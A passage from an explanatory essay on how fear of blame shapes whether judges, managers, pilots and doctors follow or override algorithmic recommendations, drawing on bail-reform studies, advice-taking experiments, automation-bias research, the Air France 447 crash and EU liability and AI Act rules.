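The roughly 150-page law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This could have changed which defendants came before the judges, so Albright excluded the affected offences. That deals with the most obvious problem, but a reform intended to reduce the jail population may have influenced judges in other ways.

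Albright suggests in the April 2025 version that recommendations reduced judges' liability. In the abstract published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright more cautiously refers only to "the cost of certain decisions", a broader phrase that also covers the effort of giving a reason and the discomfort of defying the legislature.

The blame theory is still plausible. Albright cites reports that, after attempts at bail reform, New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law required it. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. These are anecdotes, but they show that officials use recommendations to defend themselves and critics use them to attack officials.

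Other changes in recommendations have also been followed by large changes in decisions. According to Albright, David Hausman found that US immigration officials released half as many people after their system stopped recommending release. But the system's predictions changed at the same time, so officials may have released fewer people because they believed the new predictions. Shawn Bushway and colleagues found that judges passed different sentences when someone had miscalculated the recommended range. Judges would have reacted the same way whether they trusted the wrong figure or wanted protection from blame.

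### Judges before an election

A more direct test of the blame theory is to keep the recommendation the same and change how much the judge has to fear. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) did this by studying judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards.

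Judges' beliefs about the algorithm's reliability can't easily explain this, because judges learn nothing about reliability from an election date. The extra detentions also seem to have achieved little, since pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

But a judge who wants to look tough on crime before an election would also detain more people, whatever the algorithm recommended. Judges who followed the algorithm for protection should also have followed more of its recommendations to release, while judges who only wanted to look tough should have followed fewer. In Kentucky, the recommendation went against the politically safer choice, so Albright's result is better evidence, in this respect, that judges use recommendations to protect themselves from blame.

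### Managers with a forecast they could blame

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch used an online experiment to test managers' desire for protection from blame. They recruited 225 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland and kept the 143 who correctly answered questions about the instructions. Each manager imagined running a business that makes walking aids and predicted its sales for the next year. Managers earned slightly more for accurate predictions.

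An advisor, described as either a human marketing expert or an AI system, gave each manager a sales forecast. The researchers deliberately made this forecast bad by using a method unsuited to growing sales. Managers could see the advisor's past forecasts next to the actual sales and could change the new forecast before submitting it.

A manager whose final forecast was wrong by more than 10 per cent had to write a justification of at least 200 characters. Some managers were exempt if they left the advisor's forecast unchanged, however wrong it was. The researchers call the advisor "blamable" in this condition.

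| Advisor | Average change to the forecast | Average error of the final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human, no exception | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human, exception | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI, no exception | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI, exception | 5.99% | 16.97% |

With a human advisor, managers changed the bad forecast about half as much when they were excused from justifying a forecast they left unchanged. Their final forecasts were slightly worse as a result. This fits the threshold model, which predicts that people will accept advice they have reason to doubt because it protects them. With an AI advisor, the same exemption did not reduce how much managers changed the forecast.

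This is odd, because the rule excused managers equally for leaving the AI's forecast or the human's unchanged. Aschauer and colleagues think that managers expect their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than a machine. The experiment had no superior to convince, but managers may have brought the expectation with them from work, where it could well be accurate.

The same oddity helps answer the objection that managers might have left the human's forecast alone because they disliked writing, rather than to avoid blame. If they disliked writing, they should have left the AI's forecast alone too.

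That answer depends on a real difference between the human and AI advisors, and the evidence for one is weak. The test of whether the exception had a different effect for the two advisors gave a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The difference in accuracy with a human advisor was not significant either. After the exclusions, only 23 managers remained in the group with a blamable human. If the four groups started at about the same size, that group lost more than half its members, and those who remained may have been unusual.

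Managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI relied on it somewhat more to avoid blame. When they could blame it for errors, they changed its forecast by 4.48 per cent on average, compared with 6.85 per cent for the less comfortable managers. The researchers attribute this difference to the AI's social competence, but they asked the managers about their own feelings towards such systems. The result is also only marginally significant. The study would be worth repeating with a chatbot that can explain its forecast.

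### Choosing an advisor who can share responsibility

People may also consider blame when they choose whom to ask. Gazit, Arazy and Hertz examined this in *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023). In their experiment, 806 participants each imagined making a medical or financial decision, rated how responsible a human advisor and an algorithmic advisor would be, and chose between them.

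Participants considered the human advisor more responsible than the algorithm. The more responsibility they thought a human advisor would carry, the more likely they were to prefer one to the algorithm, even after the researchers accounted for how competent they thought each advisor was. The wish to share responsibility therefore drew people towards the human advisor.

Some participants also read a disclaimer that made it harder to pass responsibility to the advisor. The disclaimer changed how much responsibility they assigned to the human advisor but not to the algorithm. They apparently hadn't expected to pass much responsibility to the algorithm anyway.

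The decisions were imaginary, and participants rated the advisors' responsibility before choosing, which may have made them think more about responsibility. Even so, Gazit and colleagues' results agree with the managers' behaviour. In both experiments, people used human advisors to share responsibility more than they used machines.

In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, however, observers reduced the punishment of people who followed selfish advice by the same amount whether the advice came from a human or an AI. Decision-makers may therefore underestimate how much following an AI's advice can reduce the blame they receive, and they could behave differently if they learned this from experience. Or observers may accept AI advice as an excuse for selfishness with a small sum more readily than superiors accept it as an excuse for a bad forecast.

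A person may prefer a human scapegoat to a machine but still prefer a machine to no scapegoat. Aschauer and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Stout and colleagues, who found that people expecting to justify their decisions preferred to let software make travel arrangements for them. This could matter for a doctor working alone at night with an AI advisor, who has no colleague to share responsibility with.

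In Kentucky, judges could blame the legislature as well as a checklist. McKay quotes Albright as saying that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". People can accept this excuse without believing that a checklist can be responsible. Doctors may have the same kind of excuse if their hospital officially tells them to follow an AI system, but a doctor who consults a chatbot on her own phone would not.

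Managers' sense of their own responsibility may depend on the type of decision. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes a study in which managers felt a different level of responsibility with an AI than with a human colleague only when the scenario broke ethical norms. The sales forecast was morally neutral, and managers there did not feel more responsible with an AI than with a human either. We therefore may not be able to infer much from the experiment about how a doctor would behave with a patient's life at stake.

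### Judges who override, and how well they do it

People often override recommendations, which suggests that blame does not give them a very strong reason to follow advice. In Kentucky, judges still set money bail for about half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants after the law recommended against it. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal justice, describes the effect of these tools on bail and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent".

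In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges are right to override an algorithm that recommends releasing or detaining each defendant. They studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States.

The researchers compared each judge's mistakes with the algorithm's at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will have more who miss court or are arrested again. For a judge who released 70 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had instead released the 70 per cent whom the algorithm rated safest.

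This comparison depends on what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody knows. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would detain. The researchers used the behaviour of these people to estimate how the remaining detained defendants would have behaved, and got similar results with several methods.

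When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overriding raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

The more and less successful judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. The less successful judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. In a survey, they also placed much more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the more successful judges placed more on mental health, drug use and money.

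Other research gives reason to doubt that overriding advice improves decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues, who found that managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. They also cite a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, in which most of the doctors' departures from guidelines had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

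People who are bad at a task may be especially reluctant to follow advice. In *Theoretical, measured, and subjective responsibility in aided decision making*, people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. They generally relied on the systems sensibly, but those who were bad at the task relied too little on systems that were much better than they were, and so took on more responsibility than was best for accuracy.

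### Whether fear of blame could improve decisions

The previous section showed that a doctor who follows the system against her own correct judgment can harm her patients. If most people's judgment is worse than the system's, fear of blame could instead protect patients by stopping bad overrides. Angelova and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility but don't show whether it happens.

First, a decision-maker can do worse than an algorithm with the same release rate without doing worse than the algorithm's recommendations. Suppose the hospital's system recommends admitting 100 patients whose average risk of serious illness is 15 per cent, and a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless admission. A doctor admits 80 of them and sends home 20 chosen at random, 3 of whom will be seriously ill.

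| | Needless admissions | Missed illnesses | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows every recommendation | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Doctor sends home 20 at random | 68 | 3 | 80 |
| System picks the 20 safest to send home | 66 | 1 | 70 |

(The last row assumes that the 20 safest have an average risk of 5 per cent.)

The doctor's choices don't predict which patients are ill, and the system would have chosen much better. Her patients are still better off than if fear of blame had made her admit everyone, because the system recommends admission too often. If a missed illness were nine times as bad as an unnecessary admission, her random overrides would cause a total harm of 95, compared with 85 if she admitted everyone, so fear of blame would help.

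Angelova and colleagues compare the last two rows, which is the right way to find out who predicts better. To find out whether pressure to follow the advice does harm, we need to compare the first two. The result of that comparison also depends on how the designers weighed the two kinds of error. Kentucky's legislature chose to recommend release for 90 per cent of defendants, and no prediction about defendants could have shown that this share was correct.

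We also see only the overrides that judges were willing to make. If the threshold model is right, fear of blame mainly prevents overrides by judges who are unsure, so the overrides we see should be the ones judges were most confident about. If even these are mostly mistaken, the overrides that fear prevented would probably have been no better. But confident judges are not always skilled. Fear of blame may deter careful judges, who know the limits of their judgment, from good overrides more than it deters careless judges from bad ones.

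Even if pressure to follow the advice helped on average, it would also affect the best judges. They override the advice about as often as other judges do, so a rule that penalised frequent overriding would penalise both groups about equally. Defendants who appear before the best judges would then lose the benefit of what those judges notice.

Finally, fear of blame can cause bad overrides. Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the less successful judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, even though the arrest was almost no evidence about those defendants. The researchers describe this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright points out that it also fits fear of public criticism, since such an arrest may make every release seem riskier for a judge's career.

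On this view, a judge who expects severe blame for releasing the wrong person may detain him even though the algorithm recommends release, because the recommendation only partly protects her. Frequent overriding is therefore weak evidence that judges don't care about blame. The blame a judge risks by overriding depends on which errors others can see. Overriding the algorithm to detain a low-risk defendant is often the safer choice for her, while overriding it to release a high-risk one exposes her to much more blame.

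### Accountability and over-reliance

In the 1990s, psychologists began testing, mainly in aviation, whether people are less likely to shift responsibility to a machine when they have to answer for their decisions. They were concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* distinguishes two resulting errors. In a commission error, a person wrongly follows an automated instruction, as when a doctor gives a harmful dose because the system recommended it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not warn them, as when a doctor discharges a sick patient because no warning appeared.

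*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. In the best-known experiment on this question, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid. They made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

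The earlier example of the doctor who wants to save effort shows why this can work. She accepts the system's answers, which are right 80 per cent of the time, because working cases out herself would raise her accuracy only to 85 per cent, which isn't worth the effort. If she has to answer for her accuracy and a correct decision becomes worth 30 to her instead of 10, working a case out is worth 24.5 (after subtracting 1 for the effort) and accepting the system's answer is worth 24, so she does the work. This amplification doesn't make her favour following or overriding the system, but it can make thinking through the case worth the effort.

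But suppose she also loses 5 whenever she wrongly overrides the system. If her errors and the system's are independent, she will be wrong and the system right in 12 per cent of cases (0.15 × 0.80). She then loses 0.6 on average, which reduces the value of working it out to 23.9 and makes accepting the better choice again. A fairly small extra penalty for wrongly overriding the system is therefore enough to undo the effect of accountability for accuracy, which had led her to check it.

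People in organisations often have to justify overriding advice but not following it. Aschauer and colleagues cite research by Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin, who found that forecasters changed a system's forecasts less often, and by smaller amounts, if they had to explain each change in writing. That could be an improvement if most of their changes were bad, but they may also have stopped making good changes that were difficult to explain. The managers who could avoid giving a justification by leaving a forecast alone had the same incentive to follow the advice, as did Kentucky's judges, who had to give a reason only if they overrode the recommendation.

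Experimenters also have difficulty making experienced professionals feel more accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, told some airline pilots in a flight simulator that they would have to answer for their performance, and found no significant effect. Most professionals already expect to answer for a crash or a patient's death, so an experimenter's instruction may add very little. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and made fewer errors. But they may simply have been more careful people, so their results don't prove that feeling accountable caused the checking.

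More accountability could also lead people to trust a good system too little. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people examine advice more critically when they are held more accountable. They may then notice that a system with a very good record is still sometimes wrong, and people tend to forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. A doctor who knows she will have to defend her decision might therefore reject a recommendation because the system makes mistakes, even if she makes more herself.

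## Rules and designs that change who answers for an error

Making a doctor answer for her decisions can lead her to check the system more carefully, but it can also make her take the blame when the system fails. A hospital might even keep a doctor in the decision partly so that she can be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the human operator protects the technology's reputation.

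### The crash of Air France Flight 447

In 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Brazil to France crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that reading, so the computer handed control to the pilots and switched off the protections that normally prevent a stall.

One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The remedy is to point the nose down, and at that height the pilots had time to do it. Instead, one pulled back on his control stick while the other pushed forward, and neither could feel what the other was doing. When the nose rose far enough, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the tubes froze.

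French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems. American news headlines focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under this standard, if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes, and may have lacked practice at flying by hand.

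The pilots made a serious mistake, but Elish claims that the blame they received also covered failures by designers, managers and regulators. Headlines are reasonable evidence of whom the public heard about, but not of how much blame readers assigned to the pilots or how much the pilots deserved.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Inquiries had also traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose.

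A doctor with an AI advisor is in a worse position than those technicians. She saw the recommendation, so people may think she should have known better, and the patient's family will know her name long before anyone examines the software. Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months after the crash, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking had been off while Uber's software was driving.

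### Why keep one person answerable

There is still a good case for keeping one identifiable person answerable. Elish herself considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society cannot hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice. She also cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who described how accountability disappears when many people contribute to a computer system and everyone blames the computer. If a patient dies, the programmers, the hospital's managers and whoever set the system's threshold can all blame one another. If a doctor has to explain the decision, the family has someone to ask, and the doctor has a reason to check the recommendation before acting on it.

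A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Elish objects that automation has spread control among many people while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. But the same regulation also makes the pilot the "final authority" over the aircraft's operation. A hospital that made its doctors responsible for every decision, but gave them two minutes per patient and an AI recommendation of "admit" with no explanation, would be giving them responsibility without practical authority.

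The family's need for an explanation is a reason to make the doctor explain her decision, but not a reason to blame her alone. The manufacturer and the hospital can answer for their own mistakes while she still has a duty to explain hers.

### Taking options away

Some systems try to prevent errors by removing options, which can make decisions safer but takes away some of the control that responsibility requires. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues tested this trade-off. An alarm sounded ten seconds before participants had to act, and they then had seven seconds to choose. The software greyed out some of the six actions, but in the first nine rounds it never greyed out the one that would save the drone.

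In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, participants with only one option saved the drone more often and decided faster than everyone else. They also felt less autonomous, and this difference grew over the rounds. They found the task less meaningful than participants with two or six options did, but less demanding than those with four or six did. Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy. Restricting the options therefore made the flights significantly safer only when participants had no choice, which was also when they felt less responsible.

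The improvement in accuracy is less impressive because the single option was always correct in the nine rounds that counted, so participants could fail only by not choosing it. The software could have done as well without them. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all when safety measures undermine the overseer's responsibility and the human adds nothing.

They also conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But participants rated their responsibility for the crash in the last round, which no action could have prevented. Those with six options had no more power to save the drone than those with one, yet they felt more responsible. Some of the actions may have looked as if they would work, or participants may have remembered earlier rounds in which their choices mattered. A designer might therefore make overseers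 feel responsible by giving them options that don't work. The experiment also did not test the most worrying case for a doctor, in which the software removes the right option and leaves a wrong one.

If the hospital's software disabled "send home" for every patient it flagged, the doctor who correctly put her patient's risk at 15 per cent would have to admit him. If he then caught an infection on the ward, the hospital would be responsible for admitting him, because it had made that decision for her. She would still be responsible for examining him properly and entering the right symptoms.

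She might also find a way around the restriction. *Give Me a Choice* cites a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and tell applicants its decision. The officers began manipulating the data to influence the result. A doctor who did this would regain control of the decision, but anyone reading the record would think the software had made it.

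### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

A hospital can also leave the decision to the doctor but change how others judge it, for example by having her record her own risk estimate before the system shows its recommendation.

Having the doctor record her estimate of the risk before she sees the system's advice would help reviewers work out what risk the evidence supported. If she wrote down 5 per cent before she saw "admit", a reviewer who knows the system's error rates can calculate that the risk was 15 per cent, so she was right to send the patient home. The reviewer would still have to check that 5 per cent was a reasonable starting point.

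A recorded judgment also distinguishes doctors who would otherwise look the same. The three doctors in this table all sent home a patient who turned out to be seriously ill.

| Doctor's first judgment | System's recommendation | What a reviewer can learn from the first judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | Admit | She kept her own view despite the warning |
| Send home | Send home | She reached the system's conclusion independently |
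| Admit | Send home | She gave up a judgment that was correct |

Without a record of the doctors' first judgments, a reviewer can't tell the last two doctors apart, and both get whatever cover the recommendation provides. If those judgments are recorded, the third doctor has to explain why she changed her mind. She may have a good explanation, particularly if the system is much more accurate than she is. But a doctor who follows the system only to protect herself now leaves evidence. Recording therefore makes cover less valuable, though it does less to reduce the penalty for overriding the system.

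In the experiment on double reading, mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had also read the scan before seeing the system's flag. This is the best evidence that making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice affects blame, but the jurors may have been giving her credit for looking twice. The experiment also measured only the jurors' verdicts, not what radiologists do.

### Requiring reasons for following as well as overriding

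Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they overrode the recommendation. A hospital could avoid that imbalance by requiring clinicians to give reasons for following the system as well as for overriding it.

Let *o* be the burden of giving a reason for overriding and *f* the burden of giving one for following, in the same units as the harm of a needless admission, *C*, and of a missed illness, *L*. After a recommendation to admit, the doctor's threshold is

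(*C* − (*o* − *f*)) / (*C* + *L*)

If the burdens are equal, they cancel out and she returns to her proper threshold. Suppose a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless admission.

| Burden of overriding | Burden of following | Threshold | Decision at a 15 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% | Admits |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 14% | Admits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | Sends home |

The second row is probably the most realistic, since "the system recommended it" takes almost no effort to write. For the rule to work, the hospital would have to reject that answer and ask why the doctor trusted the recommendation for this patient.

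Writing reasons for every decision would take a lot of time. A less demanding rule would require a reason only when the doctor's recorded first judgment differs from the recommendation, whichever she then follows. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, she would have to write 3,015 reasons.

The evidence for placing an equal burden on following and overriding the AI is indirect. Fildes and Goodwin's findings about forecasters suggest that a burden on overriding alone affects what people do, but they don't suggest that an equal burden on following would cancel that effect. Equal paperwork also would not reduce a doctor's fear of being sued after a bad outcome.

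### Judging the decision by what the doctor knew

If a doctor sends home 100 patients who each have a 15 per cent chance of being seriously ill, about 15 of them will be. A hospital that investigates only bad outcomes will question just those 15 decisions, although she made all 100 in the same way. In a process-based review, reviewers would examine a sample of her decisions, including some that ended well, without knowing what happened to the patients. They would clear her if she had reasoned well, and would find fault with a colleague who ignored the AI system's warnings, even if his patients recovered.

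The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which mock jurors were more lenient, at least in the brain bleed case, when they knew how often the system raised false alarms. But they also knew the patient had been harmed, so the experiment didn't test a review that hides the outcome.

Ignoring outcomes altogether would be a mistake, because many outcomes together can be strong evidence about a doctor's judgment, even though a single bad outcome is weak evidence. If 30 of the 100 patients turned out to be seriously ill, the doctor's risk estimates were almost certainly too low, and reviewers might not notice this from her notes. Reviewers who see only notes may also reward doctors for writing good notes.

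A process-based review can also identify other people's mistakes. Elish cites Jerome Lederer, a leading accident investigator, who argued in 1974 that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened. He wanted investigators to use more specific categories, such as errors caused by the aircraft's design. A hospital reviewer could record that the screen showed no probability, or that the doctor had only two minutes to decide. The people responsible for the screen and the timetable would then have to answer for them.

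### Making manufacturers pay

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, classifies software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that, under the directive's preamble, the developer of an AI system should count as a manufacturer. An injured patient has to prove that the system was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, he may only need to show that it is likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut it.

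Suppose a defective system recommends sending a sick patient home, the doctor carelessly agrees, and the patient suffers a loss of €100,000. The patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, even though the doctor was also at fault. The manufacturer cannot avoid this liability through a contract that makes doctors responsible for every decision.

The directive doesn't reduce the doctor's own liability. The patient can still sue her for negligence under national law, which also determines whether a manufacturer that has paid the patient can recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital. In practice she may pay less, because the patient can now sue the manufacturer without proving it was careless. A hospital can be liable as a manufacturer if it developed the system itself, and the same may be true if it substantially modified a system it had bought.

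A wrong recommendation does not necessarily mean the system was defective. The directive defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect, and even a good diagnostic system will sometimes be wrong. If the doctor overrides a correct recommendation, the patient will usually have no claim against the manufacturer.

The directive is therefore more likely to help doctors who follow bad advice than doctors who override good advice, which could strengthen the incentive to follow. If patients sue the manufacturer instead of the doctor when both were wrong, a doctor expects to lose less when she errs by following the system, but just as much as before when she errs by overriding it. She might then discharge patients she is worried about, as in the earlier example of cover. This is a prediction from McLaughlin and Spiess's model, and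 there is no evidence yet of how doctors will respond.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so the old 1985 directive still applies to systems that hospitals were already using by then.

### Giving the overseer the power to override

Under the European Union's AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse the output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Another article requires the institution using the system to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

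Article 14 can increase or reduce the doctor's responsibility, though it does not allocate blame or damages. Being able to interpret and override the system gives her more of the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, so she has a weaker excuse for following bad advice. She can still be blamed if she overrides the system and turns out to be wrong. If the hospital fails to train or support her, it breaches its own duty, and part of the responsibility for the error may shift to it.

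In July 2026, the European Union postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in credit assessment, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of products already subject to safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group, so the later date probably applies to the doctor's system.

Even then, the rules will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can also relax the oversight requirements for products whose safety laws give equal protection. From December 2026 until at least August 2028, patients will be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective new medical system, but the AI Act will not yet require the manufacturer to let doctors override the system.
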